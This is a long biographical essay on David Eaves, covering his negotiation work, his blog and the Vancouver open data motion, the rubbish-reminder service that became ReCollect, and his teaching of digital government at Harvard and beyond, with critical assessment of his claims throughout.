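# David Eaves: from open-data advocate to scholar of digital government

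## Who David Eaves is and how he came to write about government

David Eaves is a Canadian scholar and practitioner of digital government, the field concerned with how public services and the organisations that run them should adapt to digital technology. He is an associate professor of digital government at University College London (UCL) and a deputy director of its Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose.

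Eaves comes from Vancouver. He entered Queen's University in Ontario in 1994 and took a degree in history there, followed by a master's in international relations at Oxford. He then worked as a negotiation consultant, and in November 2006 he started his blog, eaves.ca. In 2009 he advised the Mayor of Vancouver's office and helped draft the city's open data motion. He later co-founded ReCollect, a company whose software reminds residents when to put their rubbish out. He lectured at the Harvard Kennedy School from 2016 to 2022 before moving to UCL. Most of this comes from *About David*, the biography on his own site.

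### Four terms

Open source software is software whose code anyone may read, change and redistribute. Granting that permission is as much a legal matter as a technical one. O'Reilly's *The Mozilla Project* recounts that before Netscape released the code of its Communicator software, it had to remove everything it had no right to license and replace the removed parts that the program needed to run. Mozilla and later the Firefox browser grew from that release.

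Open data extends the same permission from code to information. It is data that anyone may find, use and share, published in a form a computer can read and under terms that permit reuse. Eaves reduced this to three tests (find it, play with it, share it), which the legal scholar Michael Geist passed on to his readers. A city that posts its rubbish calendar as a scanned image fails the second test because a programmer cannot easily build a reminder service from it, even though residents can read it.

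Digital government means redesigning public services, and the organisations that run them, around digital technology. This takes more change than open data, since an office can publish its data and otherwise carry on as before. In the Canada School of Public Service's *Reflections by David Eaves* (2026), a filmed interview, Eaves dates government computing to the 1950s, when it meant the census, payroll and other back-office work. He says that until about 2005 most governments treated the web as a place to publish, perhaps with a form to print out and bring to the counter. Letting people fill in that form online changes little, but a redesigned service would fill it in from records the state already holds, and a citizen who moved house would report the new address once.

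Such services rest on digital public infrastructure (DPI), meaning shared digital systems, governed in the public interest, that many services depend on. These are chiefly identity, payments and data exchange. A digital identity system can serve the passport office, the tax agency and a bank, whereas a redesigned passport service helps people who want passports. Eaves traces the three systems to the state's old functions of issuing birth certificates, minting coins, and setting official measures and languages. For him, a system must meet two conditions to count as infrastructure. People must converge on a common standard, which excludes a mine's private road built to the width of giant trucks. The public must also have some influence over the terms of access, even if a private firm owns the system, as when regulators stop an electricity company from cutting off a household as soon as it misses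 a bill. Eaves concedes that the term DPI is contested and that a rival definition exists.

### From negotiation to Mozilla

Eaves became interested in negotiation at Oxford and then went to a Boston consulting firm. A Harvard colleague writes in PIFF's *Teaching Digital Government at Harvard Today* that Eaves moved there because the "getting to yes" group, named for its best-known book, was at Harvard Law School in neighbouring Cambridge. By 2003 he was publishing on negotiation, and his *Publications* lists an article from that year, written with Laura Judy Visioni and Jeff Weiss, on repairing broken business alliances. His 2008 speaker's biography for FSOSS, an open source symposium at Seneca College in Toronto, describes him as consulting with Common Outlook, a spin-off of the Harvard Negotiation Project.

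The method associated with that school separates positions, the demands each side announces, from interests, the reasons for those demands. Eaves applied it to ice hockey in an early post on eaves.ca. Contract talks between the Edmonton Oilers and their forward Ryan Smyth had collapsed with the two sides at $5.4 million and $5.5 million a year, a gap that Eaves put at about 1.8 per cent of the deal's value. Working from press reports, he guessed that Smyth also cared about staying near his family, and the club about keeping a local hero who sold merchandise. One of his suggestions was to give the disputed $100,000 a year to a charity of Smyth's choice.

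His largest negotiation was over Canada's northern forest. In an older biography, Eaves says he spent almost two years advising a coalition of environmental organisations in talks with the forest industry's national association that ended in the Canadian Boreal Forest Agreement. He then served as a mediator and facilitator on committees carrying out the agreement, and later trained Greenpeace International's climate campaigners in America, Europe and Asia. This account comes from his own biographies, where he does not say which terms of the agreement his advice affected.

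Eaves's turn towards government began with a friend's complaint. He told the Canada School of Public Service that his best friend from college had gone to Mozilla to lead the design side of Firefox, and reported that everybody there was fighting. Mozilla depends on volunteers as well as paid staff, so it cannot just order its contributors to agree. Eaves saw the fighting as a negotiation problem and started to help. This is his own account, but other evidence supports the outline. A post from the first year or so of his blog describes exchanges with a "Mike B." who worked on Firefox, probably the Mike Beltzner whom Eaves thanked after a talk at a Mozilla summit. Moir (2011), in *In open source, all you have is social capital*, also mentions his work at Mozilla on keeping contributors in the community.

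In that early post Eaves argued that the main business of an organisation like Mozilla is managing the community that makes its software. A small project can ignore this because everyone knows everyone, and whoever solves a problem earns the right to be heard. Success brings in strangers who join for different reasons, so trust falls and consulting everybody stops working. Meanwhile, the easy improvements have run out and a brilliant programmer working alone can do less. Eaves therefore wanted Mozilla to train its core staff in facilitation and to agree in advance on the criteria for decisions, so that people would argue more about whether a proposal met the criteria and less about whether they liked it.

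Eaves himself raised the obvious objection that all this consulting may be too slow for a project with rich competitors. He answered that a volunteer project that copies corporate decision-making gives up the one thing it does better than a corporation. That is plausible, but he was arguing from analogy. He called his own open source credentials "more suspect" than his friend's, since they came mainly from Canada25, a policy group for young Canadians. Late in 2013, he reported in *Mozillians* that he had tried for several years, "with minimal success", to build dashboards that would track the health of the community.

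Eaves also compared open source developers with public servants, and this comparison was the one that mattered for his later career. He reasoned that both groups make public goods, yet the cultures of their organisations could hardly be more different. He began to write about what each could learn from the other.

### The blog

Eaves recalled in 2026 that this writing "became a kind of policy blog", but his early posts suggest a less direct route. When Eaves (2006) started eaves.ca in November 2006, he was undecided between writing about public policy, negotiation and his friends' projects. He hoped to write something interesting once a week for friends and family. That month's posts covered the Liberal Party's leadership race, the cost of the war in Afghanistan and the legacy of Lester Pearson, the Canadian statesman who proposed the Suez peacekeeping force of 1956. He mentioned open source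 only as one of several interests. A year later, in *My “top 10” 2007 blogging moments*, Eaves (2007) said he had started the blog as writing practice: "If writing is a muscle, this is my gym."

One of his practice posts, on Taliban prisoners, took him 15 minutes to write, and four days later the *Toronto Star* agreed to run it as an opinion piece.

By the spring of 2007 Eaves was writing about how government was organized, from a negotiator's point of view. The federal department that delivered services to First Nations also negotiated treaties with them, and Eaves wanted to move the talks to an independent secretariat whose head would report to cabinet. The minister, Jim Prentice, was instead considering letting the Indian Claims Commission impose settlements. Eaves replied that arbitration might be quicker but no more legitimate, and that the two sides would still have to work together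 afterwards. In the same weeks he asked a conference of senior federal executives to look at the logo on their name badges, a pyramid seen from below, and consider how it fit with a day and a half of speeches about less hierarchy.

### Rebuilding public institutions

Eaves wrote much of his early work with Taylor Owen, an old friend who was then a doctoral student at Oxford and now teaches at the Max Bell School of Public Policy in Montreal. Eaves guesses that they have written 50 articles together. His publications page includes eleven of them, but it stops listing newspaper pieces in 2009.

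The article he singled out in 2026 was probably "Progressivism's End", which appeared in the *Literary Review of Canada* in September 2008. As he recalled the argument, the New Deal and the years after the Second World War left behind large public institutions. One camp thinks these no longer fit their purpose and wants to tear them down, while the other opposes any change for fear that it will destroy them. The radicals are therefore now on the right and the conservatives, in the literal sense, on the left. Eaves rejected both positions. He held that institutions had to meet people's expectations, and that people now reached nearly every service through technology, even when they dealt with an official at a counter. Redesigning services would therefore be only a start, and government might have to change its own structure, as companies had.

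This is a rough description of political opinion, which Eaves offered as an observation without polling to support it. He has a better case on what people expect from government services. He remembers a meeting of federal technology chiefs in about 2005 or 2006, just after Canada had fallen from first place to second, behind Singapore, in a consulting firm's ranking. He discarded his talk and told the room that no Canadian would ever use a Singaporean government service, and that Canadians compared Ottawa with Google and with travel sites such as Kayak.

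Canada fell from third place in the United Nations' e-government survey in 2010 to 47th in 2024. Eaves suspects this is more because other countries improved than because Canada got worse. The index scores shown during the interview are consistent with that, since Canada's barely changed, from 0.8448 in 2010 to 0.8452 in 2024. However, the survey's method changes between editions, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.

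He applied the same reasoning to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting initiative that President Trump set up in January 2025. Eaves argued that voters who have given up on effective government see only a choice between bad, expensive government and bad, cheap government, and will pick the cheap one. On this view, defenders of public institutions harm them by leaving poor services as they are. This explanation of DOGE's support would need evidence from voters, which he did not supply.

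### Code for America and a contest on city data

Jennifer Pahlka, who founded Code for America in 2009, became a reader of the blog and, by Eaves's account, contacted him because of it. Her organisation places technologists, called fellows, with American city governments to build software that other cities can reuse. Aspiration, a San Francisco organisation that ran Code for America's first all-hands planning meeting, named Eaves as a collaborator in the event.

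Eaves spent most of January 2011 in San Francisco as a volunteer, heading the institute that prepared the first fellows for their cities. He counted 20 fellows, though Aspiration put the number at 24. Eaves was not a programmer, so he taught what he knew, which was negotiation and influence. There were also sessions on starting companies and projects, and other speakers covered planning. Local officials explained how a city works so that the fellows would respect the people inside it. Eaves thought the hard part of the fellows' task would be changing how a government thinks about technology, and that it was a mistake to see the task as technical.

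Some projects also carried the blog's name. *Announcing the 311 Data Challenge, soon to be launched on Kaggle* (Eaves, 2013) describes a contest using "311" data, the records of non-emergency requests, such as pothole complaints, that residents send to North American cities. Anthony Goldbloom, founder of Kaggle, which runs data competitions, had asked Eaves for an idea involving city data and offered to waive the fees. Eaves then approached Ben Berkowitz, co-founder of SeeClickFix, which runs request systems for cities. Together they assembled 300,000 lines of data from Chicago, New Haven, Oakland and Richmond, and Eaves and SeeClickFix put up $5,000 in prizes.

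Contestants had to predict how many votes, comments and views each request would attract. Eaves admitted that this would not transform any city, though it might warn a communications office of trouble or reveal which groups' complaints went unheard. He was more interested in whether one model could work across cities, which, as far as he knew, nobody had publicly tried. If it could, cities and charities might share the algorithm as common property. It would also be useful to learn that every city was different before anyone spent money on shared tools.

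Soon after the launch, with 56 days left in the contest, Eaves reported 19 teams and 56 submissions. He was struck by how freely rivals explained their methods to one another. After the contest, SeeClickFix (2014) profiled what Kaggle's prize-winners have in common. The idea of a shared algorithm remained what Eaves called a "hypothesis".

Eaves blogged often in these years. He published at least ten posts between 7 December 2007 and the holidays, and according to a later Harvard University biography he posted several times a week. Teaching slowed him down, and the blog's "public policy" tag has no posts between one from late 2015 on ministers' mandate letters and his review of 2025. He still posted occasionally in between. *Teaching Digital at the Kennedy School of Government* ran to at least five parts, and during the pandemic he reposted an article on government digital teams first published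 elsewhere. In 2026 he uses the site mostly to write up talks, including one at Chatham House and a session with the euro area's finance ministers, and to point readers to work published in other places.

### A "public policy entrepreneur"

Eaves has long described himself as a public policy entrepreneur. Political scientists use "policy entrepreneur" for someone who invests time and reputation in getting an idea adopted, usually without the authority to adopt it. For Eaves, this has meant writing about an idea, building a small working example, and then advising officials who want to go further. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, he told a parliamentary committee that he and several colleagues had made an unofficial website to gather the federal government's scattered data in one place, and that it let him push the agenda by "defining high-leverage places like that".

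Eaves had political and business interests of his own, and he was fairly open about them. He told readers in 2006 that he had done policy work for Michael Ignatieff's Liberal leadership campaign. In 2007 he announced a talk to the policy conference of Vision Vancouver, the municipal party whose mayor he would later advise. After founding ReCollect, he complained on his blog that cities' purchasing rules suited large contracts and made a product costing a few thousand dollars a year "too cheap to buy". He may well have been right about the rules, but his company sold to the cities he was describing.

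The first idea he promoted this way came from his Mozilla years. He thought that if open code could improve software, open data might improve public policy.

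## Open data: the Vancouver motion and what followed

Vancouver gave Eaves his first chance to turn that idea into policy. On 21 May 2009 the city council passed a motion, *Open Data, Open Standards and Open Source* (City of Vancouver, 2009), that endorsed three principles. The city would share "the greatest amount of data possible" with citizens, businesses and other governments while respecting privacy and security. It would move "as quickly as possible" to open standards, which are published technical rules that any supplier may follow, so that different systems can work together. When it bought or replaced software, it would put open source products "on an equal footing with commercial systems".

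The motion required the city to look for data it could release at once, and to index and publish its data in open formats. The city also had to plan the digitisation of suitable archives, and share its map data with a society through which British Columbia's governments and utilities pool theirs. Contractors had to supply data free of copyright where the law allowed, and the city had to let other cities, businesses and the public use any software it wrote. The city manager was to draw up an action plan.

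The motion set no deadlines and no number of datasets. A sceptical commenter on The Georgia Straight's article *City of Vancouver set to back open source, open standards, open data* asked who would decide which archives were "suitable", which the motion did not specify.

The software clause still let buyers reject an open source product after considering it. In IT World Canada's *Vancouver becomes role model for open source in government*, Eaves said he wanted purchasing officials to have to explain why they had passed over a free option. He did not expect the city to drop working software it had already paid for. Russell McOrmond, an open source activist in Ottawa, told the same reporter how such a rule could fail. According to McOrmond, federal purchasing officials said they allowed open source but wrote requirements that assumed proprietary software.

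### Who wrote the motion

Councillor Andrea Reimer moved the motion and Councillor Geoff Meggs seconded it. The City of Vancouver's *Report to Council* (2009) records that twelve people registered to speak. The committee heard two of them that morning, both in favour, and put the rest off until the afternoon. Metro US's *Vancouver to share data online*, which reported the vote, quoted Reimer's argument for the motion: "People pay for us to collect data, so we should make it available."

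Eaves has described his part in several ways. In his current biography, he "helped draft" the motion as an adviser to then-mayor Gregor Robertson's office. An older biography, Personal Democracy's *David Eaves*, also credits him with proposing it. In 2026 he told the Canada School of Public Service that he "wrote the motion with another gentleman", whom he did not name. This was probably Tim Wilson, a digital mapping specialist. *Andrea Reimer* (Robertson and Graebner, 2009), a report by two librarians on a talk Reimer gave that September, names Wilson and Eaves as her partners.

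Reimer also acknowledged a debt to Toronto, which she said had produced a "1.0 version" of such a motion the previous autumn. It seems fair to credit Eaves and Wilson with much of the drafting and Reimer with getting it through council, without treating the idea as new. Hui identified Eaves as a member of the executive of Vision Vancouver, Reimer's party, in *Developers spin City of Vancouver's open data into maps and VanTrash*.

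### What the city did

The city opened a trial version of its data catalogue on 15 September 2009, less than four months after the vote. It was probably not Canada's first municipal open data portal, although Eaves called it that in *The Three Laws of Open Data*. In a table of cities he compiled the same year, he recorded that Nanaimo, a much smaller city in British Columbia, had launched an open data website on 22 June without passing a motion. By 2026 he was calling Vancouver's portal "the first or second", depending on how one counts.

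Staff reported back to council on 15 February 2011. According to their slides, the City of Vancouver's *Open Data, Open Standards, Open Source (Open 3)* (2011), the catalogue began with 75 datasets and had grown to 126. The first 75 were already public, but the launch put them in open formats and made them downloadable. The site had received 206,136 visits and 45,000 dataset downloads. Popular datasets included property records, maps, infrastructure and rubbish collection schedules.

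These figures measure interest and show little about how people used the data, but there were some good examples of use. Residents mapped the city's business licences soon after staff uploaded them. Bing Thom Architects, a Vancouver firm, used city data to study how rising seas would affect the shoreline. Open data spared the firm from having to find the right official to ask, though Eaves conceded to Tupper (2010), in *Vancouver City Hall's Open Data Experiment*, that the architects might have obtained the data anyway by phoning that official.

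The city made less visible progress on the other two principles, open source and open standards. Staff had rewritten the purchasing documents and promised to compare products by fit and total cost, but their slides listed no open source product that the city had bought as a result. On open standards, the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, an American research group, wrote in *Open Standards and Open Access in Vancouver, Canada* that it expected the motion to free council videos from a format that only the latest version of Microsoft's browser could play. Almost a year after the vote, Reimer told Tupper that she still could not watch the videos on her own computer at work.

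### Three laws and a longer list

Eaves's three tests of open data (find it, play with it, share it) began as rules that a politician could remember. He wrote them on a flight from Vancouver, presented them to a panel for parliamentarians on 29 September 2009 and posted them the next day. They appear in Eaves, in *The Three Laws of Open Government Data*, as follows:

1. "If it can't be spidered or indexed, it doesn't exist."
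2. Data will not engage people unless they can get it in an open format that a computer can read.
3. Data gives people no power if the law stops them from reusing it.

"Spidered" refers to spiders, the programs search engines use to read web pages. The first law therefore concerns whether people can find the data through a search engine. Eaves illustrated the second by contrasting the city's older online map, which residents could look at but not take apart, with the new catalogue, which let them download the underlying files. His example for the third was Parliament's information, which Canadians could read and analyse but could not republish because of Crown copyright.

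He then searched the web and found an earlier list. About thirty American advocates of open government had met in Sebastopol, California, in December 2007 and agreed on eight principles. Data should be complete, primary (as detailed as when the government first collected it), timely, accessible, machine-processable, non-discriminatory (available to anyone without registration), non-proprietary and licence-free. Eaves called this list "admittedly better" for technology chiefs and their staff. He kept his own for ministers and chief executives, who could remember and repeat its three demands.

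The second and third laws cover machine-processable, non-proprietary and licence-free data fairly well, and the first overlaps with accessibility. The laws leave out completeness, detail and timeliness, and Vancouver had problems with the last two. During a trial of bicycle lanes on the Burrard Bridge, the city published daily traffic counts, but Eaves wanted hourly ones. A tidier file of daily counts would have satisfied his laws without giving him the hourly figures. Reimer described a similar problem with the city's list of drinking fountains. Someone at city hall knew whenever workers added or removed one, but the public list stayed wrong until somebody remembered to correct it. A version of the site launched in January 2010 fixed this by linking each dataset to the person responsible for it, whose updates appeared immediately.

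### The rubbish calendar

Vancouver's rubbish collection is a good test of the three laws because the schedule is hard to remember. After a public holiday, a Tuesday collection moves to Wednesday and stays there until the next holiday, when it moves to Thursday.

If people cannot find the collection schedule, residents have to guess or copy their neighbours, and programmers cannot build anything with it. Even a finished service can be hard to find. Apt613, an Ottawa website, praised the city's collection reminder app, which had an average rating of 4.7, but complained that it was "buried on ottawa.ca".

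The second law concerns the file's format. In *How Open Data even makes Garbage collection sexier, easier and cheaper*, Eaves (2009) complained that the city published its schedule only as a PDF, so that "no one can build any apps around it". He imagined a site where residents would type in their address and receive a reminder before each collection. Two weeks later Luke Closs and Kevin Jones, two Vancouver programmers, wrote to say they had extracted the data and built a rough version. Eaves had overstated the point, because a bad format makes reuse harder but not impossible. The extra work does have to be repeated each time the city issues a new calendar.

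Vancouver did worst on the third law. Its terms of use made users liable if somebody sued the city, and let the city cut off anyone's access without notice and for any reason. Richard Weait, an open source advocate, objected that the licences that Vancouver, Edmonton and Toronto had written for themselves made it legally impossible to combine the cities' data or to use it in OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain. He wanted cities to adopt a standard public domain dedication instead. A city technology official replied that the data was already in the public domain, which is hard to reconcile with the terms of use.

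A reminder service could run under such terms only as long as the city tolerated it. Vancouver had every reason to tolerate it, but a business owner might want a firmer guarantee. Eaves accepted part of the criticism. He wrote in *Launching an Open Data Business* and neighbouring posts that moving the cities to a single standard licence "should be a priority". In 2011, staff put a new licence on their own list of next steps.

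### From VanTrash to ReCollect

Closs and Jones wrote the code for Eaves's idea and named the service VanTrash. The prototype took them about 15 hours of spare time and the finished version another 50. Eaves (2009), in *Garbage Collection now IS sexy*, announced the launch that September and described his own contribution as "(meagre) skills". In 2026, however, he recalled that "we just wrote a little friendly community app".

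He hoped for 3,000 users, which he estimated was one to two per cent of the households whose rubbish the city collected. VanTrash had about 1,600 subscribers by April 2010 and more than 3,000 by September, without advertising. The service was fragile because it was run as a hobby. Closs had received about $40 in donations, paid roughly $300 a year for hosting, and pointed out that nobody was paying him to repair the server if it broke while he was on holiday.

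Eaves's estimate of the savings was weaker. He guessed that reminders would save the city the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, partly because households that forget a collection put out twice as much the following week, requiring extra trucks. A reader replied that about the same number of people probably forget every week, so the effects would cancel out. Eaves agreed that they probably would, and that only the city's data on volumes could settle the question.

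Closs (2011) told an online group in February that he had spent months rebuilding the service with Jones and Eaves. The new version, Recollect (later ReCollect), covered several Canadian cities. Email reminders were free, while texts and phone calls cost $1.50 a month, and the founders were also looking for partner cities. A year later Garkusha (2012), in *Waste Collection Data*, counted about 20 municipalities using it and pointed other programmers to Recollect's published specification for collection schedules. Anyone could have used it to describe another city's calendar, so the company was also trying to supply the kind of standard the motion had asked for.

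Cities became ReCollect's customers. Spacing (2013) reported that the company had built Vancouver's official collection app, VanCollect, which also let residents report a missed pickup. Bloomington, Indiana, turned to ReCollect because angry calls and emails were taking up most of its sanitation office's administrative time. Saving that time may explain the product's value better than the extra trucks Eaves cited, but it was the city's reason for buying the product, not a measured result.

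By Eaves's own figures, the company grew to about 50 staff and several hundred clients, mostly municipalities but also private hauliers, covering about 100 million residents. That last number includes everyone in the areas served, many of whom will never have signed up for a reminder. He says he built the company with two co-founders, presumably Closs and Jones, although ReCollect's *We Don't Just Build Tools. We Help You Foster Change* calls only Eaves a co-founder and lists the other two as directors of operations and product development. Routeware Global (2021), which sells software to the waste industry, announced in March 2021 that it had bought ReCollect, where Eaves was then chief executive.

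### Who can use the data

Michael Gurstein, a Canadian scholar of community computing, argued that publishing data may mainly help people who already have the skills, equipment and money to use it. This became the best-known objection to open data. The Vancouver examples fit his description fairly well. The first users were programmers and an architecture firm, and Reimer had argued that open data would free academics and experts from data entry.

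Eaves's early account of the policy did little to address this worry. In *Creating the Open Data Bargain in Cities*, Eaves (2009) borrowed the internet writer Clay Shirky's idea of an informal contract between a website and its users. The city would release as much data as it could, and the community, "in particular citizen coders", would use it. He warned residents that they might lose the data if they did not use it, because councils have little money and political support fades. This bargain gives programmers considerable influence over which data stays available.

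He was more careful when Andrea Di Maio, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, argued in September 2009 that the results of open data and app contests did not yet justify the excitement about them. Eaves agreed that contests risked reducing "the public" to people who can code. He wanted charities, academics and citizens' groups to take part, and said that people in Vancouver had discussed devoting any contest to homelessness, housing and the environment. He also started a public list of ideas for residents who could not program. One idea was a site where tenants in the poor Downtown Eastside could look up each building's owner, its rent and how well the landlord maintained it.

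His other answer was that the main beneficiaries would be government employees, not citizens, because staff can find data once their city publishes it. An official in Nanaimo had told Eaves that his own job was to get map data to other city staff, and that sharing it with the public cost almost nothing extra. Soon staff on Vancouver's 311 line were using VanTrash to look up a caller's collection zone because it was quicker than searching a paper map. The benefit to staff is a good argument for publishing data, but it does not answer Gurstein, who was asking which citizens gain.

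### Taking the argument to Ottawa

The federal government was, in Eaves's words, "very opposed" to open data at the time. He responded with datadotgc.ca, an unofficial website he later described to a parliamentary committee. Its name and design resembled the government's own, and volunteers filled it with data that ministries had already published. When officials said they could not release data, Eaves sent journalists to the site: "Well, they say they can't but they already do." If some departments were publishing data, a policy had to allow it, and the others could be asked why they did not do the same.

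The argument refutes the claim that releasing data is impossible in general. It is weaker against an official who objects to a particular dataset because of privacy, cost or poor quality, since those objections have to be answered case by case.

Eaves also looked for support abroad. In October 2010, after talks with activists in Canada, Brazil and elsewhere, he proposed that programmers in many cities hold an open data event on the same day. The first International Open Data Day took place on 4 December 2010, and it became an annual event. From 2015, the Open Knowledge Foundation and other groups supported it with small grants. Eaves and Closs organised Vancouver's event in 2013 with help from city staff. In *Open Data Day 2013 in Vancouver*, Eaves wrote that he was pleased with the balance between programming and engagement.

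Before that, Eaves had given evidence to the House of Commons ethics committee. In the transcript on openparliament.ca, one questioner brought up the three laws and asked Eaves to go through them, beginning with the word "spidered". Eaves was one of several witnesses. The House of Commons of Canada record includes testimony to the same committee from a city official, who said that Vancouver, Edmonton, Toronto and the official's own city, apparently Ottawa, were already working together as the "G-4". According to Eaves's Personal Democracy biography, however, his testimony set out "the core policy structure" that several governments have followed. The biography doesn't include their names, and the claim needs better support than a speaker's biography.

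Eaves had a more formal role in Ontario, where he served on the province's Open Government Engagement Team in 2014–2015, according to The Org's *David Eaves*. The team's report, *Open by Default*, is named after the rule that an office publishes its data unless it can give a good reason to withhold it. Vancouver's motion had committed the city to sharing as much as possible, which left staff to decide what that meant. Under a default of openness, staff must justify each refusal, which reverses the usual burden of proof, although somebody still has to check their reasons.

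### Open data and accountable government

In 2012 the American researchers Harlan Yu and David Robinson warned that the phrase "open government" had come to mean both publishing data in usable formats and being accountable to the public. A government can call itself open because it publishes well-formatted bus timetables, while remaining as hard to hold to account as before.

Eaves made much the same distinction in OpenForum Europe's *if you care about vibrant public debate then you have to care*, an interview with a Hamilton newspaper. He separated open data from open documents, and both from open government, which he defined as access to "the machinery of government and how decisions get made". But he expected open data to encourage open government. Di Maio had reported a British official's fear that publishing data would provoke endless freedom of information requests. Eaves answered that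 it would be good if citizens became more curious about how government works, and that it was the request system that needed repair.

Vancouver offers only modest support for this hope. In 2010 Mayor Robertson brought a separate motion to publish the budgets and expenses of his office and the council, so the open data motion had not made these public by itself. Residents did ask for more revealing material. Their most frequent requests included crime figures, council information and the contracts the city had awarded, according to staff slides from 2011. Staff planned to release the first two over the following two years, but the contracts were not on their list.

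Eaves kept reviewing the federal government's open government plans, including in *Canada's Draft Open Government Plan*, but his interest was moving from the release of data to how governments work. He told the Canada School of Public Service in 2026 that governments are "policy obsessed as opposed to being operations obsessed", and used his own company, ReCollect, as the example. Having the idea and blogging about it was "nice", he said, but the value came from carrying it out.

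## Teaching digital government at Harvard

In the mid-2010s the Harvard Kennedy School, the university's school of public policy, decided it needed someone to teach how governments carry out digital work and hired Eaves from a shortlist. Eaves's website biography dates the post from 2016 to 2022, but he told the Canada School of Public Service that he thought he had started in 2015 and had taught his first class in January 2016. Both can be true if he arrived a few months before he began teaching. *How David Eaves teaches Unit 1 (part 1)*, a guide to his lessons from Teaching Public Service in the Digital Age, puts his time in the post at eight years, which fits neither account.

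Eaves was a lecturer in public policy, and his director titles came from projects he ran alongside his teaching. Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, lists him as faculty director of digital HKS. The Belfer Center's *digital HKS Offers Leaders Tools to Understand How Digital Applications Transform Government* describes digital HKS as an independent project that produces research, courses and events on technology and the public interest. When Roy (2021) interviewed him for a Harvard series in July 2021, he was directing the Project on Digital Era Government at Harvard's Ash Center. He also taught policy analysis to master's students and ran a short course for executives, according to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank.

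### The least an official needs to know

His main course, DPI-662, Digital Government, had 110 students when he described it on his blog, probably in 2017. Some of the school's students were software engineers, and others had never had a Gmail account. Most would go on to work in fields such as housing or education, where technology would be only part of the job.

Eaves therefore set a modest minimum, which he called "minimum viable knowledge" in the interview with Roy. He wanted every student to leave with "solid BS detecting skills", able to tell when a supplier, subordinate or boss was pushing a project that would fail. He compared this to the school's statistics teaching, which produces few statisticians but helps the other students recognise bad practice. Beyond that, he hoped students could help their own departments adapt and work well with technology chiefs.

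The course covered six topics. The first was agile working, in which a team builds a small version of a service, tests it on real users and revises it, instead of planning everything in advance. Eaves wanted "more than 0%" of government work to run this way, not all of it. The other topics, in order of priority, were user needs, design, data, privacy and security. Eaves separated some topics that many teachers would merge. He taught user needs separately from design because deciding who a service is for is a political question, and privacy separately from security because, in his experience, officials who discuss them together tend to forget privacy.

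Eaves did not teach particular tools because they go out of date, students can learn them more cheaply online, and lessons in them take up time at an expensive school. He advised students against CS50, Harvard's popular introduction to computer science, for the same reasons. His students did learn one tool by submitting their assignments as blog posts.

Eaves spent most of the first class on paper. He argued that centuries of forms, files and printed rules had shaped how people in government think, so much that some believe they have gone digital once they replace a paper form with a PDF. He gave three reasons why the habit persists: organisation charts place technology among support services, new tools take time to change how people work, and senior officials care more about making policy than about administration.

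### Cases from California and India

Eaves wrote teaching cases, accounts of real decisions for a class to debate, including one on California's purchase of a computer system for its child welfare services. Many of his colleagues believed that better purchasing rules would prevent failures such as healthcare.gov, the American health insurance site that broke down at its launch. Eaves doubted this because he had seen governments make terrible choices and inspired ones, such as California's, under "virtually identical procurement rules". Requiring three bids does not show whether a supplier will cope when the problem turns out to be different from the one in the contract. He supported reforming the rules but thought that hiring people who understood technology would do more good.

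California's example shows that a good decision is possible under ordinary rules, but Eaves offered no comparison to show how many more good decisions better rules would produce.

Another case covers Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. Eaves still uses it in the last session of a course for Brazilian officials. According to the outline in *Curso Internacional de Liderança em Transformação Digital* (Schuster, Eaves and da Cunha, 2025), students prepare to discuss the system's opportunities and drawbacks and to compare its governance with that of Brazil's digital identity. They must also choose a project they could realistically start within six months.

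It is hard to decide how much a state should make depend on one identity system. On his blog, Eaves called India's Aadhaar system "nominally voluntary" because Indians would need it for important government services and bank accounts. He told Roy that shared identity and payment systems can radically lower the cost of public services, since each agency no longer has to build its own. In the same interview he warned against "enabling the leviathan" and said that a more capable government must leave its citizens able to dissent. He concluded that shared systems create both the efficiency and the danger, so officials have to design the safeguards along with the system.

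### A curriculum anyone may copy

Eaves wanted other schools to teach this material too. He and Tom Steinberg originated Teaching Public Service in the Digital Age, which experts from ten institutions launched in July 2020, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Teaching Public Service in a Digital Age* (2020). Ines Mergel of the University of Konstanz joined them as a founding editor of the syllabus.

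There was a gap to fill. In 2016 only 26 of the 170 member schools of NASPAA, the American body that accredits public administration degrees, required a class on information technology. NASPAA had dropped its own requirement because the subject was too diffuse. These figures come from earlier studies that Eaves, Mergel and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Public Service in the Digital Age*, cite in their account of the project. They list eight things a public manager should be able to do:

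1. Design services around the people who use them.
2. Anticipate risks to privacy, security and ethics.
3. Work in and lead teams that mix policy, technical and operational staff.
4. Work in short cycles and keep learning from the results.
5. Spot possible improvements and get past the obstacles to them.
6. Make government more open, collaborative and accountable.
7. Use data to make decisions and run services.
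8. Judge what a technology can and cannot do for the public.

A senior academic objected that much of this would have made sense before computers. Eaves and colleagues largely agreed, but replied that the technology changes what each skill involves. Protecting records in a filing cabinet, for instance, has little in common with protecting them in the cloud.

How they compiled the list is a bigger weakness. They interviewed more than 40 academics and practitioners, then refined the results in workshops, often with the same people. The first interviewees came from the authors' network and already believed that schools were neglecting digital skills. Of the 43 people in their table of participants, 25 worked in the United States, Britain or Canada. The list is a considered view from people who do this work, but a differently chosen group might have produced a different list.

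The project applies the principle of open source software to teaching. Its licence lets anyone copy, translate or change the material, provided they credit the project. The syllabus now exists in six languages, and teachers can replace the American and European readings with local ones.

An earlier biography of Eaves, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, mentions dozens of teachers at more than 20 universities using the project's material, while a later one from the European University Institute mentions hundreds of teachers. Eaves and colleagues report that by October 2024, 210 teachers had attended the project's workshops, and 65 had confirmed that the material was a permanent part of their courses. "Hundreds" therefore describes attendance better than confirmed use, though Eaves and colleagues reasonably expect that some teachers use the material without telling them.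 Teaching Public Service in the Digital Age's *About us* page gives more recent figures of over 450 educators trained and 40,000 learners reached.

### Bringing the digital teams together

While at Harvard, Eaves also worked with Mike Bracken and others to convene national digital teams from dozens of governments at annual meetings called the State of Digital Transformation, which the consultancy Public Digital co-hosted. Bracken was one of the technologists who had set up Britain's Government Digital Service with Francis Maude, a Conservative minister. After Donald Trump's election in 2016, Eaves suggested the technologists' alliance with Maude to worried American digital teams as a model for working with politicians they had not voted for.

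In 2022 Eaves hosted a meeting of digital leaders at the Rockefeller Foundation's centre in Bellagio, Italy. He recalls in *Data Localization is the Answer. What Was the Question?* that their governments represented at least two billion people, and that the leaders spent much of the meeting on digital public infrastructure, then a new topic.

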